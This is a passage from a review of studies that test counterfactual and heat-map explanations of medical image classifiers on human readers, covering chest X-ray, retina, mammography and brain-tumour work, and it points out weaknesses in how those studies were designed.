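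The prediction task may have favoured counterfactuals, because each one was made from the X-ray that people had to judge. The counterfactual would usually show clearer lungs if the classifier had answered "pneumonia" and cloudier lungs if it had answered "healthy". Once participants noticed this, they could work out the classifier's answer from the direction of the change. The heat maps gave no such clue, because clear and cloudy lungs differ in the same places and the researchers had removed the evidence against each label, which had confused people in a pilot study.

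In a fairer test, people would see explanations for some X-rays and then answer questions about new ones without explanations. The participants' better descriptions suggest counterfactuals would still do well. The study also had no group that saw only the original X-rays, so it can't show whether the heat maps helped at all.

Even if counterfactuals let people predict a model perfectly, this wouldn't show whether reconstructions do too, because the two give people different information. A counterfactual for "Dog bites man" could be "Dog licks man", which shows a difference that changes the word counter's decision. A reconstruction could be "Man bites dog", which leaves the decision the same and shows that the model has lost the word order.

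More recent medical studies have mostly tested other things, such as whether counterfactual images look real. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, seven ophthalmologists and four AI researchers tried to pick out a counterfactual image of a retina from two real ones. In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), radiologists did a similar task with mammograms and often gave even real images middling scores for realism. Such tests can identify a bad generator, but a realistic image may still misrepresent the classifier.

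Three neuroradiologists compared two displays in *CausalX-Net*, which presents a system for outlining brain tumours. They gave higher ratings to maps of how the outline changed without one type of scan than to Grad-CAM maps, both for ease of interpretation and for practical usefulness. But the researchers asked them for opinions, not predictions of what the model would do, and three people are too few to settle much.

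*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) leaves to future work the question of whether clinicians find its images useful for checking models. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a review of 14 studies, found that few tested explanations on the people who would read them. It recommends checking whether explanations improve doctors' decisions.
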